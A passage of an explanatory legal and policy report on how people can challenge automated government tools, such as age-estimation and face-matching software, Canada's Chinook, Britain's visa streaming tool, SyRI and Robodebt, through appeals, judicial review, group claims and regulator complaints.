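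The software is least precise at the ages that matter most in the boy's case. Even the best systems are wrong by an average of about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. An estimate of 19.5 would therefore be an ordinary error for a 17-year-old, and would hardly be strong evidence that he is significantly over 18.

Photographs taken on arrival make the problem worse. A Home Office evaluation from April 2025, obtained by Lighthouse Reports, tested seven systems on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. Only around 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, and the quality of these was "routinely worse". The best-performing system estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years. In 2025 sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose age officials questioned.

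The journalists also analysed public US government test results for a system made by Cognitec, the company the Home Office has chosen. The system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults from poor border photographs, and more than a third from good ones. The two-thirds figure comes from these tests, not from the leaked evaluation as Jha suggests.

The Home Office could reduce these errors by setting a "challenge age" above 18, so that the software would suggest treating someone as an adult only if it estimated their age at, say, 24 or more. Fewer children would be placed with adults, but more adults would be placed with children. The remaining errors would also be spread less evenly across regions of origin. At a threshold of 18, Cognitec's system was more than twice as likely to mistake a 16-year-old for an adult if he came from West Africa rather than Eastern Europe. At 24,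 it was more than ten times as likely. A West African boy is still less likely to be misclassified at 24 than at 18, even though the ratio between the two groups is higher.

To rebut an estimate, he should ask for the photograph, the estimated age, the threshold and the error rates for boys from his region. He should point out any poor light or awkward angle in the photograph. Outside evidence, such as a school or vaccination record or his siblings' ages, is better still. He can also ask a local authority for a full assessment, in which social workers interview him and consider his history instead of relying mainly on how he looks.

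Such assessments sometimes change the result. According to POST, parliament's science and technology office, officials later accepted that 17% of those they initially treated as adults in the second half of 2025 were children. Jha explains that the Supreme Court upheld the two-officer policy in 2021 on the basis that people should challenge wrong decisions individually. The boy therefore has to produce evidence about himself rather than rely on the policy's general error rate.

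He should also ask when each officer saw the estimate. If both saw "22" before forming a view, their views were not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence. The Home Office could avoid this by making both officers record a view before seeing the estimate. They should then reconsider treating him as an adult if the estimate is under 18, but if they had doubts, an estimate over 18 should not by itself make them certain.

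### The face match in the Barre case

The two sisters in Canada who lost their refugee status over a photo comparison challenged that decision in the Federal Court. The government had refused to disclose how it made the match, arguing that it was entitled to protect its investigative methods. In 2022 the court held that the refugee tribunal had accepted this argument without properly examining it. The court also criticised how the tribunal had handled the photographs and the sisters' research on the software's errors. The sisters won a new hearing, but the ruling did not automatically restore their status.

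To test a match, an applicant needs to know whether the software compared two chosen photographs or searched a large collection. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of two million visa photographs would produce about 20 false matches. An official who looks at the closest one will see a strong resemblance because the software picked it for that reason, so the official's agreement is weak confirmation of the match.

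An applicant in the sisters' position should ask for both photographs in their original quality, the similarity score, the number of photographs searched and the error rates for women like her. A trained examiner can compare features such as ears and scars, and should list the differences as well as the similarities. The applicant can also look for proof that she and the woman she was matched with are different people. If the other woman was attending classes in Canada on a day when the applicant was still in Somalia, the match is wrong however alike they look. Fingerprints would be better evidence than the photographs, if the authorities took them from both women.

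## Appealing or seeking judicial review

Tesfay, the hypothetical Eritrean applicant, can appeal against his refusal by showing the tribunal page 38 of his transcript, without mentioning software. An applicant with no right of appeal has a harder task, because in judicial review he has to show that the official reached the decision unlawfully. This may depend on what the official read and how far she relied on it.

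### Choosing a route

English courts normally refuse judicial review to anyone who has a suitable appeal, so the type of decision largely settles the route.

| Route in Britain | What it can change | Usual time limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration, such as administrative review of a visa refusal | The department can correct its own mistake, usually on the original evidence | 14 days inside Britain, 28 from abroad | The applicant pays a fee and any lawyer |
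| Merits appeal | The tribunal can allow the claim, on old and new evidence | 14 days inside Britain, 28 from abroad | Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and some applicants are exempt from the fee |
| Judicial review | The court can cancel the decision, after which the department usually decides again | Promptly, and normally within three months | The loser usually pays much of the winner's costs |

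Administrative review doesn't cover asylum refusals. But if an applicant appeals, the Home Office reviews its refusal once he has sent in his arguments and evidence, and it can withdraw the refusal before the hearing. This review suits an obvious mistake like the one in Tesfay's case. However, a withdrawal does not give the applicant asylum, and the Home Office may refuse him again with better reasons.

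Legal aid can pay for an appeal or a judicial review if the applicant has little money and a reasonable case. But a judicial review needs the court's permission, and if the court refuses, legal aid usually pays the lawyer nothing for the permission application. An untested argument about a tool is therefore a financial risk for a small firm. A claimant without legal aid who loses may have to pay for the Home Office's lawyers as well as their own.

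### When an appeal cures a tool's error

An authority can argue that a tool's mistakes do little lasting harm because a tribunal will look at everything again. This is largely right in Tesfay's case, because the transcript is accurate and the tribunal does not need the summary. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson accept part of the argument in their legal opinion for Open Rights Group, which counts a robust appeals process among the safeguards that could make the Home Office's asylum tools compatible with the human rights ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

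An automated tool may have influenced the evidence that reaches the tribunal. Suppose a caseworker receives an inaccurate dialect report before an asylum interview. She spends two hours testing whether the applicant is really Syrian and ten minutes on why he fled. The tribunal then reads a transcript full of small slips about street names, with hardly anything about the militia that threatened him. He can describe the militia in a new statement, but the Home Office will ask why he didn't say so earlier.

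Some people cannot appeal, including the boy whom border officers treat as an adult and an asylum applicant whose claim the Home Office certifies as clearly unfounded. Schwarzmann recommends a right to appeal at every stage where a tool is involved. That would help someone who has to wear an ankle tag for months, but it makes less sense for a place in a queue, because the appeal could easily take longer than the wait.

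A government can also remove someone before their appeal is heard. Under the EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, some applicants in accelerated procedures have only five to ten days to appeal. Many of them have no automatic right to stay while they wait and must ask a court for permission.

Sometimes the wait itself causes harm that no tribunal or judge can undo, such as the year an applicant spends separated from his children because software wrongly put his strong claim in the slow queue, or the nights a child spends in adult accommodation.

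### What English law rests on so far

In a Singapore lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales used two Court of Appeal rulings from 2020 to show that judicial review can deal with automated government. One concerned a benefits program that overstated people's income when two monthly salaries fell in the same assessment period. The other concerned live facial recognition by the police in South Wales. The claimants won both cases, but neither ruling depended on whether an official had relied too heavily on automated advice when deciding one person's case.

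Claimants in that position must therefore rely on general rulings, most of them older than the tools. They can also cite Open Rights Group's opinion and Sales's lectures, but neither binds a court. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, signed in February 2026, before the summary tool went live. A judge who gives a lecture has not heard both sides argue a case and may rule differently after hearing them.

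### The English grounds, applied to a recommendation

**Fair procedure.** Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that asylum seekers have a common law right to know that AI is helping to determine their claims and how, and to see the summary it produces. They reason that a mistake would have grave consequences and that applicants are well placed to correct accounts of their own lives. They compare the secrecy with disclosure failures in earlier cases, including one in 2008 in which the Court of Appeal made England's medicines assessor give a drug company a working copy of its economic model.

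The Home Office says it doesn't tell applicants about the summary tool because the tool is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript. If the caseworker did review it, the applicant already has the evidence she used, and it is harder to see how the process was unfair. If she relied on the summary instead, the applicant had no chance to respond to the document she used to decide the case.

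**Relevant considerations.** An official must take into account everything the law requires and anything obviously relevant, and must ignore what is irrelevant. Allen, Masters and Jackson think it isn't enough for a tool to have processed a fact if the caseworker never considered it. But they accept that she may use the tool's summary as an aid if she properly considers all the source material. Tesfay would therefore need to show that the caseworker overlooked page 38, and a refusal letter that doesn't mention the second detention is good evidence of that.

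The same ground applies when an official uses an output for the wrong purpose. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) warned that an official who takes an output out of context may be relying on an irrelevant consideration. For example, the red rating in the sham marriage tool helps officials choose which couples to investigate. An official who later treated the rating as proof that a marriage was a sham would be open to challenge on this ground.

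Sales also wants courts to examine whether the official considered how accurately the tool performs in live use. This is a demanding standard, because an official can hardly consider a failure rate she hasn't been told.

Under the **duty of inquiry**, an authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1970s dispute over school reorganisation. For a caseworker, it could mean opening the transcript. Allen, Masters and Jackson think it requires the Home Office to assess the tools' errors, their effect on the quality of decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives before adopting the tools, and to monitor them afterwards.

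The Home Office has since checked some live summaries, so a claimant can no longer say that it never did. But 22% of the sample failed, and the claimant can question whether it was reasonable to carry on with so few checks. However, courts generally let an authority decide how much to investigate, and step in only if its choice was unreasonable. The facial recognition ruling helps the claimant by analogy. The police lost partly because they had not satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias, though that duty came from equality legislation.

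**Material error of fact.** In a 2004 asylum case, the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it causes unfairness. The mistake must be about an existing fact, which can include what evidence was available. The fact must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the claimant must not have caused the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning.

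Tesfay should rely on the fact that he said at his interview that soldiers had detained him in 2023, which anyone can verify. Whether they did detain him is in dispute, so it isn't uncontentious. If the refusal letter says that he "reported no further problems after 2021", it misstates the evidence he gave.

A risk score is hard to challenge on this ground because it is a prediction, not an existing fact, but it is much easier to challenge a false input, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else.

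**Fettered discretion.** When the law gives an official a choice, she must be willing to depart from a general policy in an unusual case. Sales worries that officials may rely on an algorithm's result without thinking, which would deprive people of individual consideration. This ground suits challenges to decisions made with tools that recommend an action. If an officer tells a man that his ankle tag must stay on because the system recommended it, she comes close to admitting that she did not exercise her discretion. The Home Office could answer that following a tool makes treatment more consistent, which Sales notes judges increasingly value, but that answer works only if officials can make exceptions in practice.

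**Unlawful delegation.** When Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person must make it. Civil servants can act for a minister, but Sales doubts that this principle automatically extends to software. He sees less difficulty when a tool only helps an active human decision-maker.

An official's signature doesn't always make a decision lawful. In a 1970 planning case, the housing minister refused a company permission to extract gravel because the agriculture minister objected, under a policy of refusing whenever he did. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A caseworker who refuses every file the tool flags, whatever else it contains, has arguably handed over the decision in the same way.

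Barristers differ on how useful delegation and fettering are as grounds of review. Lewin and Clapp (2026), in *Decision making machines*, list both, along with the duty to give reasons, as the main challenges that automated decisions pose for judicial review. Allen, Masters and Jackson do not rely on either ground for the asylum tools because, as far as they knew, the caseworker still exercised independent judgement, though they say evidence about actual practice could change that view. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a summary does not recommend a decision for the caseworker to follow.

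**Inadequate reasons.** English law has no general duty to give reasons, but officials must give them when they refuse asylum. The courts examine these refusals with special care and, as Allen, Masters and Jackson point out, expect the reasoning to show that the caseworker properly considered every factor in the applicant's favour. Courts are also reluctant to accept new reasons that an official gives after a challenge begins. Sales suggests that they might be more flexible about later explanations of automated decisions, since automated systems often can't give reasons at the time. That flexibility should not extend to a refusal letter that a caseworker wrote herself.

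This is probably the safest ground for most claimants, because they can prove it from the letter and the evidence alone. It is also the ground that has worked in Canada.

### Chinook in the Canadian courts

Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of visa applications. The spreadsheet-based program displays information from the main case system in a more convenient form. It also offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions.

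Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, wanted a work permit to start a business installing and servicing lifts. A visa officer refused him, calling his revenue forecasts speculative and noting he had shown no evidence of clients. Haghshenas argued that the decision came from artificial intelligence and could not be reasonable until the government explained how the technology affected results. Canada's Federal Court (2023) dismissed his claim. An officer had made the decision, so the judge considered only whether it was fair and reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Haghshenas had questioned the general reliability of Chinook, the software he objected to, but had no evidence that it had changed anything in his own case.

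The judge feared that a different approach would "elevate process over substance". That is a fair objection to cancelling a sound refusal just because an officer used a spreadsheet. It is less convincing when the tool determines what the officer sees, because the court can read the whole file and find the refusal reasonable without learning that the officer read only part of it.

Later claimants had the same problem. In a 2023 Federal Court case, also about a work permit, Afzal Raja argued that Chinook had made the assessment unfair. Karas and Asadi (2026) write in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that he lost because he had no evidence that the program had caused the officer to miss an important point. HR Insider describes the case of a student named Kumar, whose file mentioned "Chinook 3+" without explanation. The court followed *Haghshenas*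 and dismissed that claim too.

Claimants who challenged the reasoning did better. Karas and Asadi describe two study permit cases from 2023, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical, not because they used stock phrases. In *Khosravi*, the officer had barely responded to the applicant's explanation of her study plan. The judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but did not find that Chinook had caused the problem in this case.

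Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering who wanted to study management, made the most thorough attempt to prove Chinook's influence. The officer saw no "logical progression" in her plans. Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They filed a 1,105-page affidavit, mostly exhibits, by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the department's technology. They also pointed out that the officer had not produced the user manuals, that her statement resembled another officer's, and that by their calculation she had too little time to review the file.

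The Federal Court (2024) called this speculative because a lawyer might have supplied the similar wording and the time estimate rested on untested assumptions. The judge also refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Mehrara could not show what the officer had seen on the screen, because the department deletes all of Chinook's output every day.

Mehrara won anyway, because the officer's reasons did not address her detailed explanation of how the course would help her run a production workshop. The judge sent the case to a different officer. Since this flaw was enough to decide the case, he held that the missing Chinook records were not relevant to it. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says the ruling entitles an applicant to know "not much at all" about such technology.

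The ruling leaves more room for challenges to sorting tools. The department also scans applications for patterns it has found in past cases of, for example, misrepresentation, and a match can lead to a "risk indicator" on a file. Mehrara's file had none, and the officer testified that she did not know what risk indicators were. The judge said that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly one with an indicator, and that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

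The burden of proof may be growing heavier. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), a visitor visa applicant argued that the officer had delegated the decision to Chinook. An article on Mondaq suggests that the ruling may mark the start of a "clear evidence" standard for proving that the use of AI made a decision unfair. Any such standard would be difficult to meet because, as *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) points out, applicants must prove the technology's effect but often can't get the information they need.

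A November 2026 ruling shows how much easier it is to challenge a decision when the error is visible. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports the case of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. A refugee adjudicator took away his status in a decision that relied on a "phantom" citation, and the judge found that this undermined the decision. Language models are known for inventing citations, but people also make such mistakes, and the man could challenge the citation without knowing where it came from.

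### A computer-generated letter in Australia

An Australian case raised the question of whether a computer-generated letter is a decision at all. A taxpayer named Pintarich owed a large tax debt with interest. In December 2014, an official entered details into a template system, which generated a letter offering to settle for about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed more interest.

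In 2018 the Full Federal Court ruled against Pintarich by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it. The letter looked like a decision, but the official had not decided to cancel the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the law had to adapt to automated systems and that people should be able to rely on what an authority sends them.

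The ruling could help an applicant argue that a caseworker who clicked "accept" without thinking made no decision. Winning that argument may do the applicant little good, because the authority could decide again, and in some systems a court can review only a decision. The ruling also lets an authority go back on a favourable letter by explaining that no official made the decision stated in it. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the official's own decision.

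### A benefits formula and a prison sentence

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged the formula that set their budgets for care. Some had suffered steep cuts and could not find out why, because the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. They sued as a group and obtained the formula through the court, and their experts found that the state had built it from badly flawed data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to due process.

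Eric Loomis lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court the same year. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could check his own answers and his criminal record, but the company would not disclose how COMPAS weighed them, so he had no way to show that his scores were wrong.

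The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It required future reports to include warnings about the tool's secrecy and limits. It also gave weight to the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The Idaho claimants had more money and better access to evidence than Loomis, but they also had a simpler argument. The formula set the budget, so once they had shown that the formula was unreliable, the state could not easily say that an official had reached the same figure independently. Loomis would have needed to prove both that the scores were unreliable and that they had lengthened his sentence.

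### When the official says the decision was her own

An official who says she made up her own mind is usually sincere, but she may not know what a summary left out. Claimants therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on her memory.

Access logs are the most direct evidence. Suppose they show that Tesfay's caseworker opened the summary at 9.02, opened the 50-page transcript at 9.40, closed it after three minutes and began drafting the refusal. In the Home Office's pilot, caseworkers with a summary took about 49 minutes to review a transcript. The logs wouldn't prove that the caseworker missed page 38, because she may have read a printed copy the day before. But she would have to explain why she had the transcript open so briefly, and a general statement that she considered everything would not be enough.

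Timing alone is easier to misread. A Canadian immigration lawyer told Daily Hive about a file whose refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which raised doubts about whether anyone had reviewed the file. The department replied that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. Software may also stamp every entry with the time the officer presses "save", so a claimant needs to know how the system records time. Mehrara's calculation failed because it lacked that kind of supporting evidence.

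Matching wording is stronger evidence of copying when it includes a mistake. Two people could easily both write "the applicant's account lacked detail". But suppose Tesfay's transcript dates an arrest to May, while the summary and the refusal letter both give March. If the caseworker had made her own mistake, and every wrong month was equally likely, she would have had only a one in eleven chance of writing March. The claimant needs the summary to make this comparison.

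How often officials accept a tool's recommendations is weaker evidence about a single file, and it means little without knowing how many of those recommendations were wrong. An individual claimant will rarely have those figures, so lawyers need to pool what they learn. Mach (2026) reports in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers* that Tao and two colleagues have started an organisation to monitor the Canadian immigration department's tools.

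English procedure makes such evidence hard to test. Judicial review usually relies on written statements, and courts seldom order disclosure or hear witnesses. Instead, the authority's duty of candour requires it to explain the relevant facts fully, including those that harm its case. Sales expects challenges to automated systems to need more expert evidence and cross-examination. He would prefer the duty to apply before a claim begins, and suggests courts should be more willing to extend the three-month limit. He thinks the authority might have to explain how the system works and what results it produces if there are signs of a systemic fault. These are proposals, so a claimant can't rely on them.

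Claimants should act before the records are deleted. In England, a claimant normally writes to the authority before starting judicial review and gives it about 14 days to answer. In the letter, the claimant should repeat any unanswered requests for the output, logs and notes, and ask the authority to suspend deletion. The claimant should also ask specifically what the caseworker read, because that answer is easier to check against the logs than an assurance that the caseworker considered all the evidence.

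Tesfay may lose even if he proves reliance, because an English court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would have been substantially the same without the error. So he has to explain why a second detention, two years after the first, could have changed the caseworker's view of the risk he faces. If he persuades the court, the Home Office will usually decide his claim again, and he should ask for a new caseworker who starts from the transcript and never sees the old summary.

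## Challenging the system instead of the single decision

If Tesfay wins, a new caseworker will decide his claim from the transcript, but the tool will keep summarising other people's interviews the same way. Tesfay can at least point to page 38, whereas other errors can't be detected from any single file because everything in the file is correct.

### Errors that one file cannot show

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for visas, and 100 in each group have the same small gap in their bank statements. A tool marks applications from the first country red and those from the second green. Officers study the red files, find all 100 gaps and refuse those applications. They skim the green files and find only ten. Each refusal letter cites a real gap, so a judge who read only one file might well uphold the refusal. The judge would not see that 90 people from the second country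 had the same gap and got visas.

A missing option is just as hard to notice. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped the detention risk tool described earlier from recommending release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. A detained man's file might contain the same "detain" recommendation it would have contained before the change, with no sign that the tool could no longer recommend release.

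The change was obvious in the totals for New York. ICE's local office released about 47% of the people the tool rated as low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% over the next two years. In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union, which had obtained the figures, and The Bronx Defenders filed *Velesaca v. Decker* on behalf of detainees as a group. A month later, a federal judge ordered the office to stop its blanket detentions and consider people individually, as the law required.

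The figures don't isolate the tool's effect, because the Trump administration had also told officers to detain more people, and officers could still release someone. The claimants did not have to separate these causes, because a blanket practice was unlawful whatever caused it.

### Who can act

| Who acts | Usual legal basis | What they can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | Judicial review, if the group has a sufficient interest | A ruling against the tool or an order to stop using it | Usually no money for the people affected |
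| Union | Its members' rights, or a joint claim with other groups | A ruling or a settlement | Rarely represents applicants |
| Data protection regulator | Data protection law | A reprimand, a fine or an order to change or stop the processing | Chooses how firmly to act |
| Borders inspector | A statutory duty to inspect the immigration system | Published findings and recommendations | Cannot order changes or settle individual complaints |
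| Ombudsman | Complaints of injustice caused by poor administration | A recommended apology, payment or change of procedure | The authority can usually refuse |
| Court hearing a group claim | A legal complaint that many people share | Payments or fresh decisions for the whole group | Much easier to bring in the US and Australia than in English judicial review |

### Visa streaming

Britain's visa streaming tool led to unequal scrutiny that reinforced itself. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that an officer who wanted to approve a red-rated application had to justify this to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green-rated applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red-rated ones.

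The tool automatically gave a red rating to applications from nationalities on a "suspect" list. A nationality could get onto the list by being associated with many "adverse events", such as overstaying or being refused a visa. In the bank statement example, the red country would end the year with ten times as many refusals as the green one, which could keep it on the list and its nationals' applications rated red.

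British equality law generally prohibits discrimination based on nationality, but ministers had authorised officers to examine some nationalities' applications more rigorously. In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, argued that the ratings went beyond this by influencing the decisions themselves. They said that a red rating encouraged officers to look for reasons to refuse, and that the loop made the tool irrational. The claim also alleged direct race discrimination, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of the charity's barristers.

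The success rates alone could not prove this, since even a perfect tool would give weak applications red ratings. The borders inspector had provided better evidence in 2017, reporting that streaming had become a "de facto decision-making tool".

The claimants asked the court to stop the tool while its operation was reviewed, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. On 3 August the Home Office agreed to stop using it, but denied discrimination. It promised a redesign by 30 October and said it would not use nationality in the meantime. The tool had kept running for three years after the inspector's warning, but the lawsuit ended its use in about two months. Because the Home Office withdrew the tool, it did not have to explain it in court, and Palmiotto notes that the tool's full details are still unknown.

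### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefit and housing records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and had no duty to tell people that it had flagged them, so few could have brought a claim of their own. In 2018 several civil rights groups sued the state over the law behind SyRI, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

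In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law breached the right to private life. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check whether the system discriminated or whether the intrusion was justified. This secrecy counted against the state because it had to justify interfering with people's privacy, whereas the applicants in the Canadian Chinook cases had to prove the software's effect and lost for lack of information. Groups challenging a secret tool should therefore look for a legal ground that puts the burden of proof on the authority.

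In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's risk model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and helped officials choose whom to investigate. The authority then applied the law so strictly that parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their own share of the fees. Thousands of families fell into debt, and more than a thousand children ended up in care.

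Palmiotto attributes these harms to the risk assessment. The assessment helps explain why officials investigated certain families, but a minor mistake could ruin those families because of the repayment rule, which would have ruined different families if the algorithm had been fair.

Parents who appealed individually often lost, because the Council of State upheld the strict rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman reported on 232 of the families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but could not order it. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the wider scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021.

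### Robodebt

Individual appeals can succeed without changing the system. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work and then claims benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits and is asked to prove otherwise. For much of the scheme, no official checked such a debt before the letter went out, so the system's output was more than a recommendation.

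In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the rulings stayed unpublished, so other people could not rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in February 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded that averaging was unlawful in Deanna Amato's case that November.

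A class action then covered everyone else. The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It cancelled the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after a royal commission had exposed how officials handled legal doubts about the scheme, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### What made some challenges quick

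| Case | Trigger | Main evidence | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa streaming | Ratings based partly on nationality | Success rates and the inspector's report | About two months from claim to withdrawal | Tool dropped, no ruling |
| SyRI | Secret profiling in poorer areas | The state's refusal to disclose the model | Almost two years from claim to ruling | Law struck down |
| Childcare benefits | False accusations of fraud | Parents' files and official documents | Over three years from the ombudsman's report to the government's resignation | Compensation |
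| Robodebt | Demands for repayment | The averaging calculation | Nine months from the first Federal Court claim to the concession | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation |
| *Velesaca* | Detention of almost everyone arrested | Release rates before and after the change | About a month from claim to order | Individual decisions required |

These times leave out years of preparation. The New York claim, for example, rested on more than six years of records. Once the claimants had their evidence, it also helped if the authority could easily stop what it was doing. The Home Office could allocate visa applications without using nationality, whereas cancelling Robodebt meant giving up large expected savings.

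*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 43 disputes about AI. Four ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In each of the four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt.

### How institutions respond

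Organisations often deny that their tool was responsible for a decision. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, said its tool only advised staff. After a false face match led Detroit police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" instead of the software. Pi and colleagues accept that blaming staff is sometimes justified. But an authority can defend a tool by pointing out that a caseworker signed the decision, then blame the caseworker when the tool is wrong.

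Institutions also play down the damage. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, officials pointed out that some people had gained hours, although nearly half had lost a substantial number. Claimants need figures for everyone affected to rebut this defence, because individual cases prove little about the system's overall effect.

A government can take years to comply after losing in court. After the Idaho ruling on care budgets described earlier, a 2017 settlement required the state to replace its formula. The state had still not finished by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. Pi and colleagues therefore advise claimants to treat enforcement as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure. A settlement that sets dates and requires public progress reports would make enforcement easier.

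Technical repair and compensation, both outcomes in the study, often come separately. Arkansas restored benefits and paid people what they had lost while resisting an audit of its algorithm. Other institutions changed a system before compensating anyone. Claimants who want both should ask for both, since an authority may offer one to avoid the other.

Pi and colleagues chose their 43 cases for variety and good documentation from 87 candidates found through an incident database, earlier research and the news. The sample therefore includes chatbots and data centres as well as government tools. It shows which tactics institutions use, but not how often they use them or how likely a challenge is to succeed. It also leaves out faults that an authority quietly corrected and people who gave up before anyone noticed.

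### The complaint about IPIC

A complaint to a regulator is cheaper than a lawsuit and doesn't require proof that a tool harmed a particular person. On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and the GPS tagging tool, using freedom of information responses and evidence from lawyers whose clients the tools had affected. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

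In its 94-page complaint, Privacy International argues that the Home Office tells people too little about the tools, has no clear legal basis for them and reuses data collected for other purposes. It also alleges that the Home Office failed to assess the privacy risks lawfully and may not have assessed the tagging tool at all, and that human review may be so weak that some decisions are in effect solely automated. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools.

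Computer Weekly says that the ICO is investigating, but doesn't quote the regulator. In early 2026, Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* said that the group had not heard the outcome, and no decision appears to have become public by early December. The ICO is better placed than the campaigners to test the claims because it can require the Home Office to show its investigators the parts of IPIC's rules that it let the department keep from the public.

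An earlier complaint suggests that this may take a long time and change little. In August 2022 Privacy International challenged a pilot in which the Home Office put GPS tags on migrants who had arrived by small boat and other irregular routes. ICO (2024) found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how far the pilot, which covered up to 600 people, intruded on their privacy. The ICO issued its enforcement notice 18 months after the complaint, when the pilot had already been over for two months. At the same pace, a decision on IPIC would come in February 2027.

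The notice did not require the Home Office to delete the location data it had collected unlawfully. According to Privacy International, the department keeps most of it for six years, and the people it tracked have no procedure for asking for earlier deletion. Guidance issued after the notice let staff request the data to "build an intelligence picture" of possible immigration offences.

The ICO was also lenient about errors at the border. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a system that includes watchlists, without a proper way to correct false records. Staff who reported an error were told to leave out personal information, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. Within ten days they had sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change anything. The Home Office did not create a temporary reporting system until October 2025. By March 2026 officers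 had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (25 November 2026) says that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. The ICO cited the Home Office's remedial work in choosing a reprimand, a formal criticism that involves no fine and no payment to those travellers.

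### The borders inspector and the asylum tools

Open Rights Group called in June 2026 for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) to investigate the Home Office's two asylum tools. In October the group repeated the request and said no independent inspection had taken place. ICIBI's *Current inspections* (2026), last updated on 27 August, lists two live inspections, and neither is about the tools. One concerns the Home Office's review of refusals before an appeal, where officials might notice that a summary had misled a caseworker if they looked for it.

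The inspector has already examined asylum decisions more generally. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework* covered training, supervision and quality checks in the second half of 2025, when caseworkers were already using the search tool. EIN reports that the inspection found decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the department cleared its backlog. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary quality checks will catch the tool's mistakes, though it doesn't show that the tool lowered the quality of decisions.

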